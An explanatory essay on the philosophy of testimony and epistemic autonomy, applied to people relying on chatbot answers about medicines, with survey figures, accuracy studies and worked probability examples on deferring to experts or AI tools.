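# When Relying on AI Answers Is Warranted, When It Costs People Their Own Judgment, and How to Measure the Difference

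## Knowing things by being told

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean anything that one party tells another as true, in speech or in writing, and also to mean coming to know things by being told. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains that testimony happens whenever one person tells something to another, so it includes much more than what witnesses say in court. Nobody remembers being born, so people learn their own date of birth from their parents or a certificate. Most of the history, geography and medicine that any one person knows also comes from testimony.

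Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that most philosophers consider testimony an important source of knowledge, perhaps the only one that could give people knowledge as deep and broad as they think they have. Philosophers disagree about how and when people learn from others. Depending on a source is therefore not a failing in itself. But some dependence is foolish, and chatbots, which answer questions in ordinary language on almost any subject, make it more urgent to work out which dependence is foolish.

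### A question about two medicines

A woman takes a blood-pressure tablet every morning and has just bought a painkiller for her back. She asks a chatbot whether she can take both, and it answers in four fluent sentences that she can, for a few days, at the normal dose. Questions like hers are common. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report that 34 percent of American adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, and 22 percent use them for information about treatments. The figures come from a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026.

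She knows a little about her source, including which company's app she opened. She understands the answer, it fits her question, and nothing in it looks odd. She may also remember that earlier answers about recipes or tax forms worked out well enough.

The list of things she does not know is longer, and it includes which version of the model produced the answer. Specialists sometimes don't know this either. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients to ChatGPT-5 in September 2025 and compared the results with those of the UpToDate interaction checker, a reference tool for clinicians. They could not confirm that the model behind the product name stayed the same over their two weeks of queries.

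She also doesn't know how often answers of this kind are wrong, or in which direction. Ceylan and colleagues asked only for major or contraindicated interactions, yet UpToDate listed no interaction at all for 349 of the model's 726 alerts. UpToDate can itself miss interactions, and an intensive-care patient on eight drugs is a harder case than a woman at home with two packets. Accuracy was much higher on simpler questions. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* tested two chatbots on four questions that patients might ask about 20 cancer drugs. Mean accuracy against specialist fact sheets was 92.7 percent for Copilot and 97.6 percent for Gemini. Some statements are still wrong at that accuracy, and they look the same on the screen as the correct ones.

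She also cannot tell whether she would get the same answer if she asked again tomorrow. In *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked three older models each question nine times. When the task was to judge the severity of an interaction between two drugs, 31 to 43 percent of runs gave the right answer, depending on the model. Current models may well be more consistent, but she cannot judge that from a single answer.

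If she now takes the painkiller because of what she read, she relies on the chatbot. To rely on a source is to act or believe on the assumption that it will be right. Warrant is whatever makes a belief or an act of reliance, such as hers, well founded. It comes in degrees and is separate from being right. Philosophers often divide warrant into kinds. Tyler Burge, for instance, uses "entitlement" for warrant that a person may have without being aware of it, and "justification" for warrant that the person is aware of.

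### Evidence first, or belief by default

The main dispute about testimony goes back to two eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers, David Hume and Thomas Reid. Hume held that people are justified in believing reports only because they have repeatedly observed that reports tend to match the facts. Reid replied that trust is strongest in childhood and is then limited by experience, whereas if it came from reasoning and experience, it would be weakest in small children and grow with age.

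Hume's successors are the reductionists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives their view as two conditions on the hearer. First, the hearer must have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. Second, the hearer must have no undefeated defeater. A defeater is information that removes or weakens the warrant for a belief, and it is undefeated if nothing else the hearer knows cancels it. Reductionists are so called because they think testimony reduces to other sources. The hearer perceives that someone spoke, remembers how such reports turned out before, and infers that this one is probably true.

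Global reductionists ask for evidence that testimony in general is reliable. This evidence is hard to gather because a hearer usually has to check what one person says by asking another, whose reliability also needs checking. Hardly anyone has confirmed enough history or biology firsthand to make the case alone. Testimony may also be too varied to have a single level of reliability, since a friend who is very reliable about their own taste in music can be unreliable about politics.

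Local reductionists ask only for evidence that this speaker is reliable on this occasion about this subject. It is easy to have such evidence about an old friend. It is harder to see how a three-year-old could have it about a parent, or a traveller about a passer-by who gives directions to a hotel, yet both seem to learn something from what they hear. Psychological evidence also indicates that people are bad at spotting false testimony, which suggests that few hearers do the monitoring reductionists expect of them. Reductionists can reply that a traveller who knows nothing about the passer-by still knows a good deal about the situation. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, offers a reply about children, though he does not press it very hard. The first reports a child hears are mostly about things in plain view, such as the cat or the toy under the piano. The child can see that the speaker sees them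 too, and so could gather evidence that people usually talk about what they are in a position to know.

Reid's successors, the anti-reductionists, hold that hearers may by default believe what they are told. Under Burge's Acceptance Principle (1993), the best-known statement of this view, a person is entitled to accept as true anything that is "presented as true" and that they can understand, "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so." Burge does not offer this as a generalisation from experience. In *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (2016), Graham reconstructs the reasoning: an intelligible assertion is, on its face, a sign of a rational source, and the capacity to understand and accept what others assert has the function of producing true beliefs. A belief formed this way has warrant if the capacity is working normally and is reliable in normal conditions, roughly those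 in which humans acquired it.

A long-standing objection to believing what we are told by default is that it permits gullibility. A reader who lands on an anonymous blog may have no particular reason either to doubt it or to believe it, and many philosophers think believing it would be irresponsible. In Jennifer Lackey's version, visitors from another planet drop a notebook, apparently in English, which records that tigers ate some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the notebook, but also no idea whether the marks really are English or whether the writers meant them seriously. Some anti-reductionists partly concede the objection by requiring hearers to stay alert for signs of untrustworthiness. This brings their view so close to reductionism that the dispute can look like one about labels, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes of one such exchange.

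Neither theory readily entitles the woman with the painkiller to believe the answer. For a local reductionist, her good experience with recipes is weak evidence about drugs, and most of what she has heard about chatbots' accuracy is itself testimony, from newspapers, companies and friends. The Acceptance Principle seems to support her more, because the answer is intelligible and presented as true. But the default that Graham describes is tied to conditions in which people learned to talk with other people. On Burge's account, a hearer who leaves those conditions without noticing keeps the entitlement, but this woman knows that a machine wrote the answer. Whether that knowledge alone is a strong enough reason to suspend the default is an open question.

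Some would deny that a chatbot's output is testimony at all. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing", because no speaker takes responsibility for its sentences. That affects what she could fairly complain about if the answer proved wrong, but she still has to decide whether to believe it.

### How facts about the source change warrant

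Much of this dispute can stay unsettled, because both sides accept that what a hearer learns about a speaker can increase or destroy the hearer's warrant for believing the speaker. Goldman gives two examples.

In one example, someone in the street asserts a sophisticated mathematical proposition. The hearer understands it but has never considered whether it is true. The hearer has good reason to accept it if the speaker is a mathematics professor the hearer knows, but not if the speaker is a nine-year-old child, even if both say the same thing in the same tone of voice.

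In the other, someone sits in a parked car with closed eyes and hears a man nearby calling out the make and colour of each passing car. It is reasonable to believe him. Then the listener opens their eyes and sees that the man is blindfolded and not facing the road. The listener no longer has any warrant for believing the descriptions, although nothing has shown any of them to be wrong and they may all have been right.

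An anti-reductionist can accept both verdicts by saying that the default stands until the blindfold defeats it, and a reductionist can accept them by saying that the listener's evidence has changed. Goldman takes this as reason enough to move on to practical questions about whom to believe without first settling the foundations. The example also softens the philosopher John Hardwig's claim that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily "blind", since a layperson who cannot judge a claim may still learn a good deal about the person making it.

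The woman with the painkiller could come across two kinds of defeater. The leaflet in the packet may list her blood-pressure tablet among the medicines to avoid, which is direct evidence against the chatbot's answer. Or she may notice that she mistyped the drug's name and the chatbot answered about a different one. Her mistake removes her reason for thinking the combination is safe, though it isn't evidence that the combination is dangerous. A defeater can itself be defeated, as when a pharmacist tells her that the leaflet's warning applies only to a higher dose.

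The chatbot gives her little of the evidence that Goldman's listener had. That listener could tell a professor from a child, or notice a blindfold, just by looking. A model can answer questions about two drugs in the same even prose, even when it has good grounds for one answer and poor grounds for the other.

A person can be warranted in believing something false, or believe something true with little warrant. Suppose she asks a pharmacist, who consults a current database and tells her the combination is safe, and a year later researchers discover an interaction that nobody had suspected. She was still warranted in her false belief. Graham lists this among the familiar facts about warrant: one mistake by a competent, honest speaker doesn't remove the hearer's warrant, much as an optical illusion doesn't make it unreasonable to trust one's eyes. Now suppose instead that no interaction exists,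 and her neighbour takes the same combination because an anonymous stranger on a forum was enthusiastic about it. He is right that it is safe, but he had almost no warrant for believing so. One good outcome is therefore weak evidence of how well someone relied on a source. A long run of outcomes is stronger evidence, because warrant is supposed to be a good route to the truth.

Philosophers also disagree about where warrant comes from. Reliabilists hold that it is enough for a belief to come from a process that yields mostly true beliefs. Internalists require that the believer have access to rational grounds. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) defends the internalist standard and argues that chatbots increasingly meet reliabilist criteria for knowledge but fail internalist ones. If reliabilists are right, a better model could improve the woman's warrant without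 her knowing that the model had changed. On the internalist view, the improvement does nothing for her warrant until she has some reason to believe in it. The Stanford entry describes a hybrid in which the speaker must actually be reliable and the hearer must have at least enough reason that relying on the speaker is not irrational. That seems the most workable standard for her case, because it requires more than accuracy she knows nothing about but doesn't require her to verify the chatbot's track record herself, which most people haven't done even for their pharmacist.

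### Why counting users is not enough

Most published statistics on dependence on AI are counts of use. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports Pew's finding that 49 percent of American adults have used a chatbot, up from 33 percent in 2024. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, found that 32 percent had used AI for health information or advice in the past year.

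The survey can record the same answer for two people who rely on a chatbot very differently. One patient asks it about taking two medicines together, then reads the leaflet and asks a pharmacist about anything still in doubt. Another asks the same question and takes both tablets without checking. Counting use may even rank people's reliance in the wrong order, since a heavy user may ask mainly questions whose answers they can check, while someone who has used a chatbot once may have risked their health on its answer.

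More specific questions help somewhat. In KFF's poll, 58 percent of those who used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider. The other 42 percent are still a mixed group. Some had asked about a cold and didn't need a doctor. Others may have had no doctor to go to. Of all those who used AI for health, 19 percent gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. Someone with no doctor to go to may get no advice at all without the chatbot, and any judgment of their reliance on it has to take that into account.

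Asking people whether they are satisfied does not close the gap either. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47 percent of people who use chatbots for health call the information extremely or very helpful, and only 5 percent call it not too helpful or not at all helpful. The second patient, who swallowed both tablets, would probably call it helpful too. In another Pew poll, reported by Healthcare Dive, 45 percent of frequent users rated the information highly accurate, compared with 13 percent of occasional users. The poll does not show whether frequent users have learned from experience that the answers are good, were confident to begin with and so ask more often, or have grown confident through familiarity, whatever the quality of the answers.

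Good reliance depends on both the person and the source, so testing either one alone won't measure it. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an experiment with leading chatbots of late 2024, whose medical knowledge was already hard to improve on. People who used them to diagnose a described case named the condition 35 percent of the time on average, while people who used Google did so more than 40 percent of the time. Users gave the chatbots information a little at a time and sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis.

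Nobody can observe warrant directly, so researchers would need an indicator, a measurable quantity that tracks it as an exam mark tracks knowledge of chemistry. Checking that an indicator tracks what it should is a technical problem, but researchers cannot begin until someone has said what makes reliance healthy. If the share of adults who ask chatbots about their medicines fell by half next year, one observer could call it a recovery of independence and another a loss of good advice. Without an account of healthy reliance, no further counting would settle which of them was right.

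## The case for depending on experts, and what autonomy is

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that on most subjects people do worse when they judge for themselves. Anyone who welcomes a fall in chatbot use as a recovery of independence assumes the opposite. Hardwig believes many things without having the evidence for them, for example that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because life is too short and much of the evidence takes years of training to reach.

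### Hardwig's argument

Hardwig's argument concerns an expert who has evidence for a claim and a layperson who has none. But the layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons to believe the claim. Hardwig's opening premise is that this gives the layperson good reasons to believe it too.

B's reasons for believing p are grounds for thinking that A carried out the inquiry needed to settle whether p is true. Hardwig denies that these grounds are evidence for p, because the case for p is no stronger after B hears of A's work than it was before. He adds that a chain of people taking one another's word must end with someone who holds the evidence. Almassi (2007) replies in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* that B's good reason about A is itself evidence for p. Ordinary usage favours Almassi, since a woman who learns that a pharmacist approved her two medicines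 has learned something that makes their safety more likely. Little in the rest of the argument depends on this dispute, because Hardwig needs only the weaker point that B's reasons rest on A's.

He then makes B's position as weak as he can. B has not done the inquiry, lacks the competence to do it and might never acquire it. B cannot assess the merits of A's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig puts himself in this position with respect to relativity, having struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus. He still thinks B's belief is rational. He argues that a complex culture contains far more knowledge that bears on people's beliefs than any one person can learn. If B's belief were irrational, most beliefs in such a culture would be irrational too, and individuals would become less rational as the culture's knowledge grew.

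Hardwig concludes that a rational layperson will sometimes refuse to think for themselves, because their own judgment, without training or inquiry behind it, is worse than the expert's. Kant made "think for oneself" a basic rule for avoiding error, but Hardwig calls the ideal behind it romantic and unrealistic. A talented person could learn enough to stop depending on any given expert, and people can choose where to make that effort. But someone who made the effort in every field would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Hardwig thinks that even a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the problem and then make their own diagnosis.

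B still depends on others after checking on an expert. If B asks other physicians which local cardiologist is best, B takes the word of a further person, C, that A's reasons are good. In Hardwig's words, B has "extended and refined" the dependence. Similarly, someone who looks up how a chatbot scored on a medical test relies on whoever ran the test. The check may still be well worth making, because it can lead to a better source.

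B may raise objections, but A has to judge whether they are any good, and B may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems sound to B. B can reasonably refuse to defer for reasons that bear on A's trustworthiness, such as A having a stake in the outcome, lying, or covering for colleagues. Hardwig observes that such reasons matter more to laypeople than to A's peers, who can test A's arguments directly.

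Experts are in B's position for most of their working lives. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting its data, and many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the article. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the theoretical revisions that the result might require. Hardwig argues that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the community knows it and no single member does.

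A chatbot fits awkwardly into the role of Hardwig's A. B has reason to think that A did the inquiry, but a language model has not done inquiry such as running drug trials. The user's reasons for trusting an answer must therefore concern either how often such answers are right or the people whose inquiries it draws on. The answer alone gives the user little information about either.

### What laypeople can find out, and what experts owe them

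Goldman objects that if trust were as blind as Hardwig describes, laypeople would lack rational justification for it, even if they gained knowledge. The word "blind" comes from Hardwig's later paper, from 1991, which first calls trust "at least partially blind" and then drops the qualification. The objection doesn't quite fit his 1985 argument, which requires the layperson to have good reasons for trusting the expert. But Hardwig says little about what those reasons could be, and what he does say is discouraging. He thinks a layperson may catch an obvious quack by asking the right questions, but would generally need a doctor's knowledge to confirm a suspicion about their own doctor.

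Goldman is more hopeful. He compares the layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime and has no view about who committed it, but can find out whether each witness was there and how well each can see. Expertise is harder to test than eyesight, but if laypeople can find out anything comparable about experts, they can defer carefully or carelessly, and it would be wrong to treat all their trust as equally blind.

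In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén argues that experts should keep forming their own views, even if it is rational for laypeople to defer, because agreement among experts is evidence for everyone else. He applies this to what experts accept, meaning what they adopt a policy of treating as true in a particular context. They can still take their colleagues' views into account in what they privately believe. For example, a doctor giving a second opinion sets the earlier diagnosis aside and reports what the symptoms and test results show, even if she privately gives her colleague's view some weight.

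Dellsén supports this with a short proof. He measures how far experts' acceptances of a hypothesis H depend on one another by a ratio:

Dep = Pr(all the experts accept H) ÷ the product of each expert's own probability of accepting H

The ratio is 1 if their verdicts are statistically independent, and it rises as they agree more often than independent verdicts would. Competent experts would score above 1 even if they never spoke, because they respond to the same facts, so the measure is useful mainly for comparing groups that are otherwise alike. Dellsén compares two groups whose members are individually just as likely to accept H and who are jointly just as likely to accept it when it is true. By Bayes's theorem,

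Pr(H, given that all accept it) = Pr(H) × Pr(all accept it, given H) ÷ Pr(all accept it)

The numerator is the same for both groups. The less dependent group has the smaller denominator, so its agreement makes H more probable.

In an invented example of this effect, 100 of 200 patients have a disease. Every doctor diagnoses it in 80 of the sick patients and wrongly in 20 of the healthy ones. Two doctors who heavily influence each other both diagnose it in 70 of the sick patients and in the same 20 healthy ones, so when they agree that someone is ill, they are right 70 times out of 90, or 78 percent. Two doctors who are more independent of each other also both diagnose it in 70 of the sick patients, but share only 10 mistaken diagnoses. When they agree that someone is ill, they are right 70 times out of 80, or 88 percent, although each is individually no more accurate than the first two.

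The proof assumes that both pairs agree equally often about sick patients. Real doctors who stopped following each other would probably agree less often about those patients too. Dellsén accepts that autonomy may make agreement rarer or slower, and he claims only that autonomy always has some value, which other considerations can outweigh. His argument is compatible with Hardwig's advice to laypeople but adds the condition that deference works best if the people at the end of the chain have not all been deferring to one another. This condition matters more when a whole population consults the same source.

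### Three meanings of autonomy

Philosophers use "epistemic autonomy" for at least three things: doing without other people's word, governing one's own deference, and keeping the ability to judge. Three people can serve as test cases for each definition. Two are the patients who asked a chatbot about their medicines: the careful one, who then checked the leaflet and asked a pharmacist, and the careless one, who took both tablets and would have done so on any fluent answer. The third is a pharmacist who chose an AI tool for its excellent record and has used it for years to check drug interactions. Suppose she no longer notices when an answer is wrong. Experiments are needed to show how often reliance weakens skill in this way, but a hypothetical case is enough to test a definition.

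#### Doing without others' word

In their *Introduction* to a collection on epistemic autonomy, Matheson and Lougheed quote the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker's description of a supposed ideal, a person who takes nobody's word for anything and accepts only what she has found out with her own faculties. Fricker thinks a human being who tried to live that way would be "either paranoid, or severely cognitively lacking, or deeply rationally incoherent".

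By this standard all three people have lost autonomy, and so has Hardwig when he believes that smoking causes cancer. Dellsén's version is milder because it treats autonomy as a matter of degree and holds that only direct influence reduces it, as when someone simply adopts another person's opinion instead of weighing the evidence for herself. Yet every act of deference still reduces autonomy, whether or not it is wise. The careful patient defers to a chatbot, a leaflet and a pharmacist, while the careless one defers only to a chatbot, so counting deferrals would make the careful patient the less autonomous of the two.

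#### Governing one's own deference

Fricker's own view is closer to self-government. In *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, Fricker (2014) distinguishes weak deference, in which a person accepts a report on something she had no firm opinion about, from strong deference, in which she gives up a firm opinion for someone else's. On Fricker's account, a person should defer weakly if and only if she has empirical grounds to think the speaker is an expert on the topic, and strongly if and only if she has empirical grounds to think the speaker is more expert than she is. She uses her own faculties to build a picture of the world, including who is reliable about what. In a later essay that Matheson and Lougheed summarise, Fricker argues that trusting someone's word leaves self-government intact as long as the trust rests on evidence of trustworthiness. A further dispute is whether the expert's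 verdict should then replace the hearer's own reasons or only add to them.

Matheson and Lougheed also quote T. M. Scanlon, who allows an autonomous person to rely on others' judgment if the person can offer independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct. Hardwig's chain makes "independent" hard to interpret, since most of what a patient knows about a cardiologist comes from other doctors. The requirement is reasonable if the reasons must be independent only of the source being relied on, but requiring independence from everyone would bring back the ideal that Fricker rejects.

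The careful patient meets the standard because she has reasons for consulting each of her sources and would notice if the leaflet contradicted the chatbot. The careless patient isn't governing her deference at all. Brown, in *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, also finds that patients' dependence on medical experts isn't troubling in itself, though she adds that clinicians' expertise is probably deficient in several ways.

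Whether the pharmacist still governs her reliance on the tool depends on how she would find out that it had got worse. If she was counting on spotting wrong answers herself, she can no longer tell when to stop using it, because she has lost that skill. If her hospital audits the tool and she reads the audits, she still governs her reliance without it.

In *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, Levy (2023) accepts the substance of such accounts but wants to rename the virtue. He imagines philosophers on another planet who praise a virtue called "shouting down" and then explain that people with it mostly listen respectfully. He thinks "intellectual autonomy" is nearly as misleading, because people with that virtue mostly think with others or defer to them. He also suspects the word lends respectability to calls to "do your own research", though he partly admits that his evidence about public attitudes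 is largely his own impression.

Levy proposes replacing autonomy with "intellectual interdependence", a term he takes from Heather Battaly, who treats it as a second virtue alongside autonomy. Interdependent thinkers do more than obey. They look for signs of competence and consensus, consider whether a claim is plausible, and contribute what they know themselves. Levy concedes that they might be too easily intimidated, so that a group loses the benefit of independent minds. He answers that dissent does most good when it goes through institutions such as peer review, and that dissenting in this way is still thinking with others. Dellsén's doctor is an interdependent thinker in this sense, since she works separately for her patient's sake.

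Levy also concedes that a person who grows up among reliable informants might appear to have the virtue of interdependence while accepting everything indiscriminately. Someone whose chatbot is nearly always right is in much the same situation, and her habits will look fine until the first serious error. Replacing the term "autonomy" with "interdependence" does not help to detect this problem, and Levy has not given up the older term. In October 2026, he and J. Adam Carter published *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, whose subtitle includes the words "epistemic autonomy". They argue that autonomy worth having requires dependence on other people and on tools.

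#### Keeping the capacity to judge

In *Autonomy by design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) examine how AI systems that support decisions affect autonomy within a particular field of skill. They treat skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgments in that field, as one of the two main components of this autonomy.

Under this definition, the pharmacist has lost something, with or without audits. But neither patient had any competence in pharmacology to lose, so the definition does not distinguish the careful patient from the careless one. Requiring everyone to have the capacity in every field would not help, because Hardwig would then lack autonomy about relativity through no fault of his own. People also let some skills lapse with little harm. A test of retained capacity therefore needs an account of which capacities matter and for whom.

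In *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) try to account for these considerations by describing autonomy through four typical features, each of which a person can have to a greater or lesser degree. Autonomous people figure things out for themselves, trust others with good reason, form beliefs in ways that do not bypass their own cognitive abilities, and believe conscientiously. The chapter's main cases are two people called Agnes who use Grammarly, a program that suggests corrections to a user's writing. One is a nine-year-old, who has minimal autonomy when she uses it. The other is a professional editor, who keeps a high degree of autonomy because she is competent to judge the program's suggestions.

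Bracker and van Woudenberg also identify "autonomy self-deception", in which people become dependent while still believing they are competent. The pharmacist could easily fall into it. She used to check the tool's answers, but now she only glances at each one before approving it and sincerely believes she is still checking. If a survey asked whether she verified the tool's output, she would say yes. This self-deception also damages her self-government, because she wrongly thinks she would know when to stop relying on the tool.

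The graded account describes such cases well, but it doesn't settle how to weigh its features when someone ranks high on one and low on another. The careful patient, for example, figures out very little for herself but has excellent reasons for her trust. A low score also doesn't show a loss by itself. The nine-year-old may be on her way to becoming a good writer, or the program may be keeping her from it, and watching her use it once isn't enough to tell which.

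### The definition that separates the cases

If autonomy means doing without others' word, all dependence counts as lost autonomy, so the definition can't distinguish the warranted kind. If autonomy means retained capacity, the definition covers the pharmacist's loss but doesn't explain what is wrong with the careless patient's reliance. Self-government is a better definition, so long as it includes the abilities that governing oneself requires. A person must be able to tell a good source from a poor one, notice signs that something is wrong, and stop relying on the source when she should. These abilities require much less than expertise. The careful patient doesn't need to know pharmacology, but she does need to know that a pharmacist is a sensible person to ask and to recognise when two sources disagree.

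Epistemic autonomy is a person's ability to govern their own beliefs, including whom to believe and when to stop believing them. The careful patient relies on others with warrant and keeps this ability. The careless patient relies on them without warrant, but she may still have the ability and could start using it. The pharmacist without audits is worse off in one respect, because she can no longer tell when she should stop relying.

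Even with audits, the pharmacist's lost skill matters to other people. The careful patient went to her for a second judgment on the chatbot's answer. If she only passes on what the same model told her, the patient has consulted one source twice and probably doesn't know it.

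## Whether an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons

Suppose a pharmacist thinks that two drugs are safe together, and an AI tool with a better record than hers gives the opposite answer. She has good grounds for accepting the tool's answer, but philosophers disagree about what she should do with her own reasons. Preemptionists hold that the verdict of a more reliable source should replace them. On the total evidence view, the verdict is a strong reason that she should weigh alongside her own. This disagreement matters for autonomy, because someone whose own reasons no longer count has little cause to keep forming judgments.

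### The track-record argument

Linda Zagzebski, the best-known preemptionist, adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. For Raz, a legitimate order replaces the other considerations for and against an act rather than being added to them. Zagzebski applies this to belief. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, quotes her thesis that an authority's belief "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". He takes this to require that a person adopt the authority's belief, with the same degree of confidence, and then hold it only because the authority does. The person need not forget her old reasons, but they no longer support her belief.

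The main argument for this also comes from Raz. He imagines someone deciding whether to sell some shares, who knows only that a financial expert makes the right decision more often than she does. The argument runs as follows:

1. On questions of this kind the source is right more often than the user, and the user has no way of telling which particular verdicts are mistaken.
2. If she always adopts the source's verdict, she will make mistakes exactly as often as the source does.
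3. If she gives her own judgment enough weight to prevail in some disagreements, then in those cases she swaps a verdict that is more likely to be right for one that is less likely to be right.
4. She will therefore make more mistakes than the source, and can match its record only by letting its verdict replace hers.

Suppose the source is right 95 percent of the time and the user 70 percent, and both answer the same 1,000 yes/no questions. A user who always follows the source gets 950 right. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 320 questions, and the source is right on 285 of those. A user who keeps her own answer in one disagreement out of five, chosen at random, gets 900 right.

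The argument compares the source with the user, so it does not establish that the source is reliable. Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, imagines Al, who is very likely to be wrong about some question, and Sue, a second-year student who is only slightly less likely to be wrong. Al does better by copying Sue than by judging for himself, but that does not warrant believing what she says. Similarly, a chatbot's answers about tax law may be more reliable than its user's and still not reliable enough for the user to believe them.

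### Weighing the verdict with one's own reasons

The total evidence view gives a different result for the same two people. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and that the two people's errors are independent, meaning the source is no more likely to err on questions the user gets wrong. Taken alone, the source's answer has odds of 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, of being right, and the user's has odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33 to 1. If they disagree, the odds that the source is right are 19 to 2.33, a probability of about 89 percent. If they agree, the ratios multiply to about 44 to 1, a probability of about 98 percent that their shared answer is right.

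On both views, the user accepts the source's answer in every case. But a preemptionist user is 95 percent confident whether or not she had reached the same answer herself. That figure is correct as an average over all 1,000 questions, but the source is wrong about 11 percent of the time when she disagrees and about 2 percent when she agrees. Her judgment never changes which answer she accepts, but it is still worth making because it identifies the answers that most need checking.

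Keren uses this difference against the track-record argument. Someone with shares must either sell or not sell, but someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgment. If the user in the example suspends judgment whenever she and the source disagree, she ends up with 15 false beliefs instead of 50, but she also gives up 285 true ones. If she counts a true belief as a gain of 1 and suspended judgment as 0, suspending judgment is better only if she counts a false belief as a loss of more than about 8. That would be a strange weight to give a mistake about a film's release date, but a reasonable one for a mistake about two medicines, where she can also put off taking the second tablet until she has asked someone else. Keren still thinks preemption is often justified, though not for Raz's reason.

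### When the source has already used the user's evidence

The 89 percent figure assumes that errors are independent, which preemptionists have good reason to question. Grundmann argues in *Preemptive Authority* that an expert has usually considered whatever evidence a layperson has, and has weighed it better. A layperson who adds her evidence to the expert's verdict therefore counts it twice. He compares her to someone who sees widgets that look red and then learns that a red lamp is shining on them. Their red appearance, however vivid, no longer gives any reason to think they are red.

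Jäger reports a probabilistic reply from Katherine Dormandy. If an authority believes something and the hearer has a further reason for it, the two together support the belief better than the authority's word alone, provided that the reasons are consistent, logically independent and do not make each other less likely. But the hearer's reason must also still favour the belief once she knows the authority's verdict, and Grundmann denies that it does.

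Accuracy rates alone are not enough to determine which of them is right about a given pair. The table compares the independent case with one where the user is just as accurate but her judgment adds nothing to the source's.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | User's judgment adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| They agree and are right | 665 | 686 |
| They agree and are wrong | 15 | 36 |
| They disagree and the source is right | 285 | 264 |
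| They disagree and the user is right | 35 | 14 |
| Chance the source is right when they agree | 98% | 95% |
| Chance the source is right when they disagree | 89% | 95% |

In both columns the source gets 950 questions right and the user 700. But in the right-hand column the user tends to make the same mistakes as the source, as she might if she had learned the subject from the articles the model was trained on. In that case, preemption gives exactly the right level of confidence. Lackey (2016), in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, concludes that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them. The two columns support that conclusion.

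Grundmann defends only a restricted preemptionism, in which an expert's verdict cancels a layperson's reasons if those reasons belong to the expert's field and the layperson has no reason to think the expert overlooked them. It can be hard to know whether an expert overlooked something. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called it nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him, not knowing whether the instructor had considered his calculations.

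### Absurd answers and overconfident users

Critics of preemptionism often bring up a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. If the doctor's word cancels all the patient's own reasons, she seems to have no grounds left to reject the advice. Zagzebski replies that the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority. Grundmann thinks this reply brings back the reasons that the doctor's word was supposed to cancel. He argues instead that the patient has evidence from outside the doctor's field, because she would have heard of such prescriptions if other doctors gave them. He accepts that in an isolated community with only one doctor, a patient could rationally believe the advice.

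The total evidence view deals with the case more simply. If the patient's background knowledge makes the odds a million to 1 against the prescription, the word of a source that is right 95 percent of the time improves them by a factor of 19, but they are still more than 50,000 to 1 against. The weakness of this answer is that people are also very sure of things that are false. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another with no car behind it. Switching to the remaining door doubles the contestant's chance of winning from one third to two thirds. Grundmann cites studies in which about 85 percent of people did not switch. Someone who is certain that switching makes no difference will reject the mathematician's answer as confidently as the patient rejects the pills.

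Worsnip suggests in *Deference to Experts* that an ideal thinker might give their own assessment a little weight, but that real people overrate theirs and may do better to set it aside. In the running example, a user who is right 70 percent of the time but believes she is right 97 percent of the time will overrule the source in every disagreement, and so get 700 questions right instead of 950. Worsnip adds that people below some threshold of competence are likely to make things worse by including their own judgment, as when untrained people try to read raw climate data.

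These are strong reasons for caution about one's own judgment, but they do not show that an accurate assessment of it should count for nothing. The total evidence view already gives no weight to the verdict of someone who knows she is guessing. Doubt about the source, by contrast, gives one's own judgment more weight. Suppose the user is only 80 percent sure that the source has its 95 percent record, and thinks that otherwise it does no better than a coin toss. When they disagree, the chance that the source is right falls to about 72 percent. Most people who use chatbots have at least that much doubt about the reliability of the answers to their particular question.

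### Lange's account of deference to AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this debate to AI systems. He calls a system an artificial epistemic authority if it fills the role of a human authority. To do so, it must be much better placed than the user to reach some goal, such as true belief, and able to help the user reach it, and the user must correctly recognise this. The system need not have beliefs. Zagzebski's own definition also allows this, since she counts an object or even a strategy as an authority, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*.

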